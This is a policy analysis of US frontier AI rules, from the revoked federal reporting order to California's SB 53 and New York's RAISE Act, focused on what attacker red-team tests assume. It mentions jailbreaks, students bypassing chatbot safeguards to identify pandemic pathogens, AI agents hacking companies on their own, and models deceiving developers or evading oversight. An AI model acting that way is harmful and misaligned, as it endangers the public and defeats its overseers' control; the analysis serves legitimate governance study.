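The Bureau of Industry and Security's descriptions of the attacker varied. Its explanation of the proposed rule asked for the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on biological weapons in the hands of "non-state actors", along with the order's other interim subjects. This wording supports the view that companies had to disclose any tests they ran but did not have to run them. The bureau's press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), describes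 red-teaming as testing for dangerous capabilities, such as making it easier for "non-experts" to develop weapons. It also mentions misuse by "foreign adversaries", who may have many experts. The two documents therefore describe at least three different attackers, and the press release's version of red-teaming is capability evaluation.

The comment period on the proposed rule closed on October 11, 2024. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as not finalized in mid-November. The bureau had cited Executive Order 14110 as part of its authority for the rule, and the order was revoked in January 2025.

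### What the revocation ended

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. A second order, on January 23, directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the old one and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with a policy of strengthening American dominance in AI. It also called for a national action plan within 180 days but put no new testing or reporting duty on developers.

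The revocation ended the instructions for the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports on models, red-team results and computing clusters, and for NIST to write red-teaming guidelines. It did not change the Defense Production Act, but the act does not require anyone to report on AI models until the government uses the act's powers to ask. AI 600-1 remained available as voluntary guidance, and AI 800-1 remained a draft.

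Before then, the duty operated through a survey. Commerce sent it on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning large models. The Federal Register text calls the survey mandatory, while the press release calls it a pilot. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a September 2024 law firm summary, confirms that major developers had responded.

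Commerce wrote that the survey had collected information "responsive to the requirements" of section 4.2(a), which called for red-team results. Some companies therefore probably submitted results, but neither the department nor the law firm confirmed this. The Defense Production Act prohibits officials from publishing such answers unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defense. If a company described its assumed attacker to the government in 2024, the description has probably remained confidential.

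### Voluntary testing since 2025

The government had meanwhile begun testing models under voluntary agreements with their developers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the U.S. AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the industry's main contact for voluntary testing. The center cannot require a company to sign a testing agreement.

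By autumn 2026, the center had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and was poorly equipped to set standards. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, it had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April, a new director lost the job within days of being hired. The next resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST as acting director. The center had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why its reports on the safety of AI systems had stopped.

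The center's independence is also in doubt. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently begun informally supervising the center's staff. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in October that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. Critics quoted by ABC News feared that officials might soften findings to suit the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center influence and money. The end of publication is the more immediate loss for anyone hoping to learn what attacker federal testers assume.

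NIST has continued to measure models. In July, Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* on NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, which uses exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas. Because this evaluation measures capability, testers can do it without defining an attacker.

A 2026 executive order directly addresses frontier models and asks companies to share previews of powerful new ones with the government before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. This appears to be Order 14409, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* proposes ways to strengthen. The paper argues that the public should not have to trust institutions about AI's high-stakes outputs when it could have verifiable evidence.

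On August 3, 2026, the White House announced that it had finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. It did not release the document, the testing metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later found that the text was still unpublished. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the framework described the attacker, or how carefully.

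Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the testing framework covers hacking and came weeks after AI agents had broken into companies on their own. The draft AI 800-1 addresses people who misuse models, so it leaves out agents that act on their own. Measuring hacking ability is relevant to both dangers, because a skilled model can help a criminal or break in unprompted.

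In September, Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but the administration did not explain how it would check compliance. The Associated Press contrasted this with car safety, where federal researchers crash-test cars with dummies, publish the data and set national standards. Unlike carmakers, which face tests designed by someone else, AI companies that join the pact may still be designing their own, and the federal government does not require any developer to run one.

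### Federal efforts to displace state law

With no federal duty, the binding rules on frontier models come from the states, and the Trump administration has tried to limit them. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, President Trump directed the Attorney General to create an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, solely to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department set it up in January 2026. The order's suggested grounds for lawsuits include that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or conflicts with existing federal regulations.

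The order also told the Secretary of Commerce to list state laws that were too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. It singled out laws that make developers disclose information in ways that might violate the First Amendment. This matters for frontier models because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not require red-teaming by name and rely largely on risk frameworks that large developers must publish and follow. A state that also made developers describe the attacker their tests assume would be compelling another disclosure, and might face the same First Amendment objection.

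A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. To displace one, the administration needs a court to strike it down, Congress to override it, or a valid federal regulation that conflicts with it. The December order therefore left SB 53 in place, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month.

The order also called for draft legislation that would replace state AI laws with a single national policy. It listed subjects the legislation should leave to the states, including child safety and the states' own purchases of AI, but not catastrophic risk from frontier models.

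A bipartisan draft bill of June 2026 proposed a national law with testing provisions. The draft is not binding, but its approach could leave less protection than the states now provide. If Congress displaced the state duties and required testing without specifying an attacker, every developer could choose its own, and no state could require a stronger one.

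## What does California's SB 53 require developers to test and disclose?

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest AI developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk and then follow it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and most of its provisions took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not require "red-teaming" by name and does not contain the word "testing". It refers instead to assessing risk, and it lets developers decide what attacker, if any, to assume in an assessment.

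SB 53 comes closest to addressing red-teaming in its definition of the incidents that developers must report. When a model deceives its developer, the deception counts as an incident only if it happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The legislature evidently knew that developers deliberately try to elicit such behavior, but it mentioned the practice only to exclude the results from incident reports.

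### Which developers the law covers

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, wrote that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the computing threshold at the time, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. They expected other major companies to cross it soon.

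Only large frontier developers have to publish a framework or summaries of their risk assessments. Section 22757.12(c)(2) requires the summaries only from large developers, although Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes them as a duty of all frontier developers. Other frontier developers publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date, languages, intended uses and general restrictions. A company with $400 million in revenue could therefore release a model above the compute threshold without telling the public whether anyone had tried to misuse it in testing.

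By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update these definitions. This duty does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk or methods of assessment. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under the law, can make rules only about accepting federal incident-reporting standards in place of California's. SB 53 does not direct any agency to describe an attacker, though Executive Order 14110 had given NIST the chance to do so.

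### What the framework must describe

Section 22757.12(a) lists ten subjects and requires a large frontier developer to describe how it "approaches" each. The table covers the six most directly related to testing.

| Paragraph | What the developer must describe | Words describing an attacker | Who chooses the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2) Thresholds | How it defines and assesses the capability levels at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk | None | The developer |
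| (3) Mitigations | How it applies mitigations based on those assessments | None | The developer |
| (4) Review | How it reviews the assessments and the adequacy of mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house | None | The developer |
| (5) Third parties | How it uses outsiders to assess risks and the effectiveness of mitigations | None | The developer, unless it lets the outsiders choose |
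| (7) Weight security | How it protects unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer | "internal or external parties" | The developer, within those two groups |
| (10) Internal use | How it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models | "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms" | The law names the model as one adversary; the developer decides what it can do and whether to add a human one |

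Paragraphs (2) and (3) start with capability, which a developer can measure without defining an attacker. But the developer does need a defined attacker to find out whether the mitigations work, and the law's only guidance on this is the words "adequacy" and "effectiveness".

A threshold can specify a type of attacker. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing, quoted two examples from the industry. OpenAI had written that its models were close to being able to "meaningfully help novices create known biological threats", which specifies an attacker with little expertise. Google had set a threshold at significant help with high-impact cyberattacks that cut the overall cost or resources by a factor of ten or more, but did not specify whose costs had to fall. A tenfold saving might make a large difference to a small criminal gang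 and hardly matter to an intelligence agency. The committee cited both statements in support of adding thresholds to the bill, but neither its amendment nor the final law requires a threshold to specify an attacker.

Paragraph (5) may require very little. Committee staff wrote in their September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a developer that never hired outside testers could comply by saying so. A framework with no assessment at all would be harder to defend, since paragraph (2) presupposes that the developer has thresholds and some way of checking them.

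The phrase "internal or external parties" appears only in paragraph (7), which covers theft of or tampering with model weights. Developers therefore have to consider disloyal employees as well as outside hackers, but "external" covers anyone from a teenager to a foreign intelligence service. The law has no comparable phrase for misuse, where the attacker may be an ordinary paying customer. It mentions "malicious uses" once, in the legislature's opening findings, which explain the law's purpose and impose no duty.

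A definition of the attacker could still come from a standard incorporated under paragraph (1), which covers how a developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". NIST's AI 800-1, with its three profiles of biological attackers, would have been an obvious candidate if it had been finished. Even then, developers would have had to describe only their approach to the standard, and could have explained why they preferred different profiles.

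Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, said developers "will be defining their own safety protocols" and would then have to follow them, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). Developers can face a civil penalty for breaking their own frameworks, which gives the law force but also gives them a reason to draft vaguely. A developer that promises 200 hours of attacks by experienced jailbreakers violates its framework if it stops at 150, but it would have much more room if it promised only "appropriate" testing. A developer can also change the attacker its framework describes, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

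### Which attackers does "catastrophic risk" include?

Every assessment under the framework concerns catastrophic risk, so the definition of that term does more than any other provision to determine which attackers matter. A risk must meet two conditions. It must be a risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model would also have to provide expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. The Future of Privacy Forum lists the harm and the three kinds of conduct as if any one were enough, which would make the law far broader than it is.

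The weapons clause covers a model "providing expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a weapon. "Expert-level" describes the help but doesn't specify who receives it. The term could be read in two ways, and a model might pass a test based on either reading but fail a test based on the other. It could mean the kind of help an expert would give, in which case a tester might play a beginner who needs teaching. It could also mean help good enough to be useful to an expert, in which case the tester should know the field and ask about its unsolved problems.

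The legislative record offers more support for assuming the attacker is a beginner, but a developer could also cite it to support assuming an expert. Committee staff wrote that each listed capability would once have required expert knowledge, which suggests a concern about people who lack it. They also described an MIT classroom exercise on whether chatbots could help people without specialized training cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the students had got around safeguards and identified four potential pandemic pathogens. But in the same analysis, staff warned that a model could guide someone in making a previously unknown pathogen, which a trained scientist with a laboratory would be more likely to attempt.

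The final wording on cyberattacks leaves out many human attackers. The July draft covered a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", but the enacted version counts an attack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If criminals have a model write an exploit, then check its work and direct the attack themselves, they are supervising it. On the natural reading, the clause does not cover their attack, even if it causes $2 billion in damage. A court might read "oversight" more narrowly, as supervision by someone trying to prevent harm, and the act requires courts to construe it liberally. Even so, a developer that tests whether its model would assist skilled hackers is probably doing more than this clause requires.

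The clause on evading control is about the model's own behavior. It fits a model that escapes monitoring but fits theft poorly, since stolen weights leave the developer's control without the model evading anything. Jailbreaking is harder to classify because the model does what its developer forbade, but at a user's direction.

High damage thresholds narrow the definition further. An AI agent that breaks into a company without human direction meets the conduct part of the definition, but if nobody is hurt and losses stay under $1 billion, the incident itself is not a catastrophe under the law. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 had not covered a hack involving OpenAI, and that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this gap a mistake.

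### "Foreseeable and material"

A catastrophic risk must also be "foreseeable and material". The law defines neither word and sets no probability threshold. Foreseeability seems to exclude attackers whom nobody could reasonably have anticipated, but few attackers fit that description once a company's own staff have written about novices, terrorists and hostile states. Materiality probably excludes remote risks, so whether a risk is material can depend on the choice of attacker.

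The definition concerns the risk from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model, so it makes sense to add up the risk from everyone who might exploit it. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 novices would attempt an attack and that the model gives each a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding where they would otherwise have failed. The chance of at least one such success is then about 1%. If two expert groups would also try, and the model gives each a 1 in 50 chance, that adds about 4%, for a total of nearly 5%. A developer that considered only novices would report about a fifth of the risk and might call it immaterial.

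The definition also excludes risks from information that is already public "in a substantially similar form", unless the only other source is another foundation model. A developer therefore cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives it too, but it can point to a textbook. Whether the information is accessible then depends on the reader. A postdoctoral researcher could piece together a method scattered across 30 journal articles in a week, while a novice might never find the articles or understand how they fit together.

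SB 1047, the broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, used a layperson as the standard, excluding harms from information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from other sources. SB 53 dropped the reference to an ordinary person and added the phrase "substantially similar form". The new wording still takes some account of novices, since a model that combines 30 articles into one set of instructions and answers follow-up questions has arguably produced something in a different form. But a developer that assumes an expert attacker can more easily treat the same output as already public and exclude it from the assessment.

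### The transparency report

A large frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A model card or system card, the document that companies already tend to publish with a new model, is enough if it contains the required information. For a large developer, that includes summaries of:

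- the assessments of catastrophic risk it carried out under its framework;
- the results;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part;
- other steps it took to fulfill the framework.

A summary does not have to identify the attacker, the testers' level of access or the number of attempts. Two companies could both summarize their results by saying that red-teamers failed to obtain weapons instructions, even if one company's testers made ten attempts per request and the other's made a thousand. The law encourages disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice, but expressly does not require them.

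The developer also influences when a new report is due, because its framework describes how it decides that a model is "substantially modified". The phrase refers to the model, but many safeguards are separate components. A company that loosened an output filter without changing the weights might conclude that it had not modified the model, even though an attacker would face a weaker defense.

Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the concern behind it allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A detailed account of how a terrorist might use the model could reasonably be redacted. However, these rules cover only what a developer has written down, so if a summary never mentioned an attacker,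 readers get no sign that anything is missing.

A company does not have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only in-house, because SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Instead, the developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and reports to the office in writing. The wording is similar to that of the federal order, which called for the results of any red-team testing companies had done. SB 53 is somewhat stronger, because a developer that promises internal assessments in its framework must carry them out.

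The July draft would have required companies to publish their internal assessments on their websites. The final law keeps summaries of the assessments confidential, limits access to staff who need them, and exempts them from California's public records law. Committee staff noted that the most serious risks may emerge well before release, when the law requires the least public disclosure. If a company assumes that a rogue employee might use an unreleased model to commit crimes, or that the model might sabotage its overseers, a few state officials may learn of it, but they are entitled only to a summary.

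### What SB 1047 would have required

Federal and state texts on frontier models have seldom described an attacker in detail, but SB 1047 did. Section 22603(a)(1) of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) called for reasonable cybersecurity protections against unauthorized access, misuse and unsafe modification, appropriate to the risks, "including from advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". The bill defined an advanced persistent threat as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources. Such an adversary can attack by several routes, including cyber, physical and deceptive ones, usually to establish a lasting presence in an organization's systems.

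That definition covers skill, resources, methods and goals, so it provides much of an adversary specification. It gives no figures, but an amateur working for a weekend would not meet it. *A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, called the clause the bill's "single biggest flaw". The post quoted a version that did not limit the duty to "reasonable" protections. The bill the legislature passed did, so a company would not automatically have violated the law whenever a hostile state broke in.

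That clause was about defenses, however, and the bill's testing provisions named no attacker. A developer had to identify a testing procedure that took "reasonable care to evaluate" whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the bill's term for mass casualties and comparable disasters. The bill came closer to specifying an attacker's access, because developers had to describe how their tests dealt with modifications made after training, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning, adding tools and removing safeguards. Testing only what someone could do by typing into a chat window would not have been enough.

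SB 1047 would also have indirectly exposed the developer's choice of attacker. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have required a developer to record its tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". Nobody can repeat a red-team exercise without knowing what the testers were trying to do, what access they had and how long they spent. The bill did not require developers to publish those records, but an annual auditor would have had access to unredacted material.

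In the passages of his veto message that the committee quoted, Newsom complained that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of where they were used, and he wanted regulation based on "empirical evidence and science". He did not object in those passages to the clause on sophisticated attackers, but Wiener's new bill, which was built around transparency, did not include it.

### How SB 53 lost its testing language

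SB 53 contained testing language for a time. The committee's amended draft of July 2025 required developers to describe "in specific detail" the testing procedures they used to assess catastrophic risk, including risk from misuse. The table compares that draft with SB 1047 and the enacted law.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 as amended in July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
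| Testing | A procedure that takes reasonable care to evaluate the risk | Testing procedures described in specific detail, including for misuse | The developer's approach to defining and assessing thresholds |
| Repeatability | Records that let third parties replicate the tests | A statement of how far outsiders could reproduce the assessments | No provision |
| Cyberattacks | A model conducting one on critical infrastructure, or giving precise instructions for it | A model conducting or assisting in one | A model conducting one without meaningful human oversight |
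| Attackers in the security clause | Advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors | Internal or external parties | Internal or external parties |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Release | Forbidden at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban | No ban |

The July draft would also have required developers to explain in their transparency reports why their evidence led to the stated results, and to disclose any limitations in the assessments behind a decision to release. They would have had to report how much time and access outside testers had, whether those testers were independent, and what constraints the company had placed on them. Readers could have used these facts to estimate what kind of attacker the testers could imitate. The only detail about outside testers that the enacted law requires is the extent of their involvement.

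The audits that the July draft scheduled for 2030 would have done less to expose testing against a weak attacker. Committee staff wanted auditors to judge "whether appropriate methodologies are being used", but the amendment assigned them two narrower questions: whether the developer had substantially complied with its own protocol, and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear for them to tell. An auditor could not have objected if a developer clearly specified a weak attacker and tested against it. The second question might still have helped, because an auditor could have reported that a promise to test against "relevant threat actors" was too unclear to check.

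In September, the legislature removed the audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and simplified the disclosures. Committee staff wrote that these and other changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. There was also a practical argument against the audits, as commenters on a draft of the state's expert report on frontier AI had warned that the field had too few qualified auditors and no settled standards for them to apply.

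Leaving methods to developers has a rationale besides political compromise. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy: companies hold much of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. But a red-teaming result is poor evidence if the developer doesn't disclose which attacker it tested against.

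Newsom has since signed bills on independent auditing, as Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) reported in September in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*. According to de Boer, in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*, the bills set up a system for certifying auditors, with a full registry due by January 1, 2029, but do not yet require an audit of any model.

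## What does New York's RAISE Act require, and what did its 2026 amendment remove?

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on December 19, 2025, referred to "sophisticated actors" and required developers to describe their testing in detail and keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests. On March 27, 2026, Hochul signed an amendment that replaced that text with one close to California's SB 53. From January 1, 2027, the amended law requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risk. It does not explicitly require red-teaming, and its operative text does not contain the word "testing".

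### The bill that passed in June 2025

The original bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), passed both houses on June 12, 2025. It applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Before deploying such a model, a company had to implement a written "safety and security protocol", publish it with redactions, and show state officials a nearly complete copy on request.

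The protocol had to describe cybersecurity protections that would reduce the risk of unauthorized access to the model, or misuse of it, "including by sophisticated actors". The bill did not define a sophisticated actor, whereas California's vetoed SB 1047 had defined an advanced persistent threat. The word "including" meant that a developer had to plan for attackers at every level of sophistication, but the bill did not specify how much money or time the most capable would have.

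The reference to sophisticated actors appeared only in the clause on protections. The next clause, on testing, required the protocol to describe "in detail the testing procedure" for evaluating whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The procedure also had to evaluate whether someone could increase that risk in any of several ways:

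- misusing the model;
- modifying it;
- running it with more computing power;
- combining it with other software;
- using it to create another frontier model.

It also had to cover the possibility that the model would evade the control of its developer or user.

This list partly specifies an attacker without identifying one. Modifying a model requires more than chat access, so the developer would have had to consider attackers with fine-tuning access or stolen weights. The clause mentioned computing power but left out the attacker's skill, money, time and number of attempts.

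The bill required developers to implement the protocol, which had to contain a testing procedure, so a developer that tested nothing would have broken the law even though the bill did not explicitly order testing. The bill also prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Developers had to record their tests and results in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and keep the records for five years after they stopped deploying the model. This clause, identical to one in SB 1047, would have indirectly recorded the developer's choice of attacker. But the bill did not require developers to publish these records, and officials could request only the protocol.

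One clause in the definition of critical harm could have excluded some attackers. Harm inflicted by a human attacker counted against the developer only if the attacker's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of the developer's activities, those activities were a substantial factor in the harm, and better design or security could have prevented it. An attack by a skilled terrorist group may be foreseeable without being probable. A developer could have argued that such an attack fell outside the definition, even though the protocol had to address sophisticated actors.

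The legislature had already weakened the bill before passing it. An earlier version on the New York State Senate's website required annual independent audits. It counted harm by a human attacker if the developer's activities had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely", which would have made it easier to count harm by a terrorist who had a model's help. It also required developers to record the tests used in "any assessment" of the model, while the version that passed covered only assessments required by the law or the developer's own protocol. That change would have allowed a company to run exploratory attacks outside its protocol without recording which ones succeeded.

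### Why the legislature replaced it

New York governors can agree to sign a bill on condition that lawmakers then amend it, a bargain known as a chapter amendment. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) explains that Hochul used this process for the RAISE Act. The version she signed was due to take effect after 90 days, on March 19, 2026. On March 27, she signed the amendment, which postponed the start to 2027, so the original version bound developers for about a week at most.

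In her memorandum on signing the bill, Hochul objected that it would impose "broad compliance obligations" on large models "without adequate specificity", as quoted in a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In a longer passage that Berman and Oberfield quoted, she described the agreed changes as clarifications, which would include requirements to publish frameworks with "standardized criteria" and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill already required developers to publish a protocol and to report incidents within 72 hours, so of these only the standardized criteria were new.

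The sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, described a harder negotiation. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), Hochul opened with a text nearly identical to SB 53 and at first treated it as her best offer. Legislators then won back several provisions, including the 72-hour deadline, a requirement to describe safety measures in "detail", and a new oversight office. They did not win back the ban on releasing unsafe models. Gounardes still called the result "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said it proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

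Berman and Oberfield attributed the governor's changes to pressure from technology companies and other interested parties. Their explanation and Hochul's can both be true, since companies have reason to lobby against a vague ban. But a concern about vagueness doesn't explain why the amendment also dropped the requirement for replicable test records, which was one of the bill's more exact duties.

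### What the amendment took out

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the full text of the amendment, Senate Bill 8828. The table compares the amendment with the version Hochul signed in December.

| Subject | Signed December 2025 (S6953-B) | Amended March 2026 (S8828) |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers in the security clause | "sophisticated actors" | "internal or external parties" |
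| What the security clause protects | The model, against unauthorized access or misuse | Unreleased model weights, against unauthorized modification or transfer |
| Testing | A testing procedure, described in detail | How the developer handles defining and assessing capability thresholds, described in detail |
| What the assessment must look for | Misuse, modification, more computing power, other software, new frontier models, evasion of control | Capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk |
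| Records | Detailed enough for third parties to replicate the tests | Published summaries of assessments and results |
| Release | Forbidden at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | A review of assessments and mitigations as part of the decision |
| Harm by a human attacker | Counts only if the attacker's conduct was a probable consequence, among other conditions | No separate rule |
| Reportable misuse or theft | Malicious use or theft of the weights, or unauthorized use of the model, if it showed an increased risk of critical harm | Unauthorized access to the weights, or their modification or removal, if it causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk |

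The amendment replaced "sophisticated actors" with "internal or external parties," removing the law's only indication of how capable an attacker might be. But the new phrase, which also appears in SB 53, explicitly mentions insiders, whom the old one covered only by implication.

The amendment also removed misuse from the operative text. A developer must still consider whether its model could provide expert-level help with a weapon, which implies that someone is asking for that help. But as in SB 53, none of the framework's ten subjects mentions a customer who jailbreaks a released model.

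The change to incident reporting may affect future tests as well as enforcement. Under the original bill, a jailbreak that gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm would probably have been reportable as "unauthorized use", even if nobody was hurt. Officials could have learned from such reports who was attacking frontier models and how, and testers could have used the reports to choose realistic attackers to simulate. Under the amended law, developers generally do not have to report a jailbreak unless it leads to a catastrophe.

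City & State reported that the agreed text would replace the release ban with a duty to include a warning in the safety plan. The final amendment contains no such duty. The nearest provision requires developers to describe how they review assessments and "adequacy of mitigations" when deciding whether to deploy a model. A developer could describe a careful review, conclude that the model was dangerous, and release it without breaking any express prohibition in the statutory article.

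The amendment broadened the law in other respects. It lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to more than 50 and adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk, which treats a model evading control as a danger in its own right. It also dropped the "probable consequence" test for human attackers. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026), a chart for the Future of Privacy Forum, described the replacement as a broader standard. Developers now have less excuse to ignore a rare but foreseeable attack by experts, provided the risk is material.

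### Is the new text more specific about testing?

The amended law describes the required documents in more detail than the original did, but it is less specific about tests. The old protocol had five elements, some of them very general, while the new framework has ten named subjects, and the law also sets out what a transparency report must contain. These details would make it easier for a lawyer to check whether a company has published the right documents. Hochul's complaint was also reasonable as it applied to the release ban, because the bill never said how much risk was "unreasonable" and developers could have faced penalties for guessing wrong.

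The original bill required a testing procedure to evaluate whether someone could modify the model dangerously, so a company that tested its model only through a chat window and never checked the effects of fine-tuning would have had a deficient protocol. Under the amendment, the same company could describe its chat-window assessment in detail, follow that description, and have a good argument that it had complied.

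Gluck observed that neither New York nor California explicitly requires specific tests, which leaves open how much testing a company needs to do. Michael Borgia, a partner at Davis Wright Tremaine, saw many similarities between the old protocol and the new framework, but said in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that the framework puts more emphasis on assessing and mitigating risk. That fairly describes the framework's headings, but the protocol specified more about what an assessment had to examine.

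The legislature could have answered the governor's objection by making the original testing duties more specific. It could have defined "sophisticated actors", as SB 1047 had defined its strongest attackers, or set out how to judge whether a risk was unreasonable. It could also have restored a clause from the earlier version that required protocols to be specific enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. The amendment instead removed most of the text that these changes would have clarified.

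### What New York adds to California's law

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, another law firm's summary, slightly overstates the similarity when it calls the two states' frameworks and transparency reports identical. California asks a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York asks "in detail" how it "handles" each subject. Gluck thought the change of verb might make no practical difference, or might modestly suggest that New York expects working procedures as well as general principles.

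The words "in detail" are probably more useful than the new verb. A company that writes only "experts conduct rigorous adversarial testing" in its New York framework has described a practice, but not in detail. State officials could argue that a detailed account of how a company judges its safeguards has to identify whom the safeguards are meant to stop. The company could reply that the law lists ten subjects, that the choice of attacker is not among them, and that it has described the listed ones at length. The question will stay open until an official or a court decides it, but the officials' argument would be harder to make in California.

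New York has also created the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within its Department of Financial Services to carry out the law. Fees on large frontier developers fund the office. Its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer who previously ran compliance at an AI security company, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade and may try to play a similar role in AI.

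A large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement on file with the office to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that DIGIT had opened registration by mid-November 2026. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and the company must renew it at least every two years. None of the listed items concerns testing. The statement must also contain "all the information required by the office", but a court would probably not read those words as allowing a question about assumed attackers, because the list that follows them covers only who owns and runs the company.

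DIGIT also has more control over assessments of internal use. A California developer can choose any reasonable schedule for sending officials summaries of these assessments, but a New York developer needs DIGIT's agreement to use any schedule other than the standard three months. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to consider asking to send summaries less often. DIGIT could agree in return for fuller summaries that describe the rogue employee or uncooperative model the company had in mind.

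From January 2028, DIGIT must report every year to the governor and legislative leaders, and it may recommend changes to any part of the act. It could therefore advise the legislature to define an attacker, even if it decided that it could not define one itself. California's corresponding review covers only which models and developers the law applies to.

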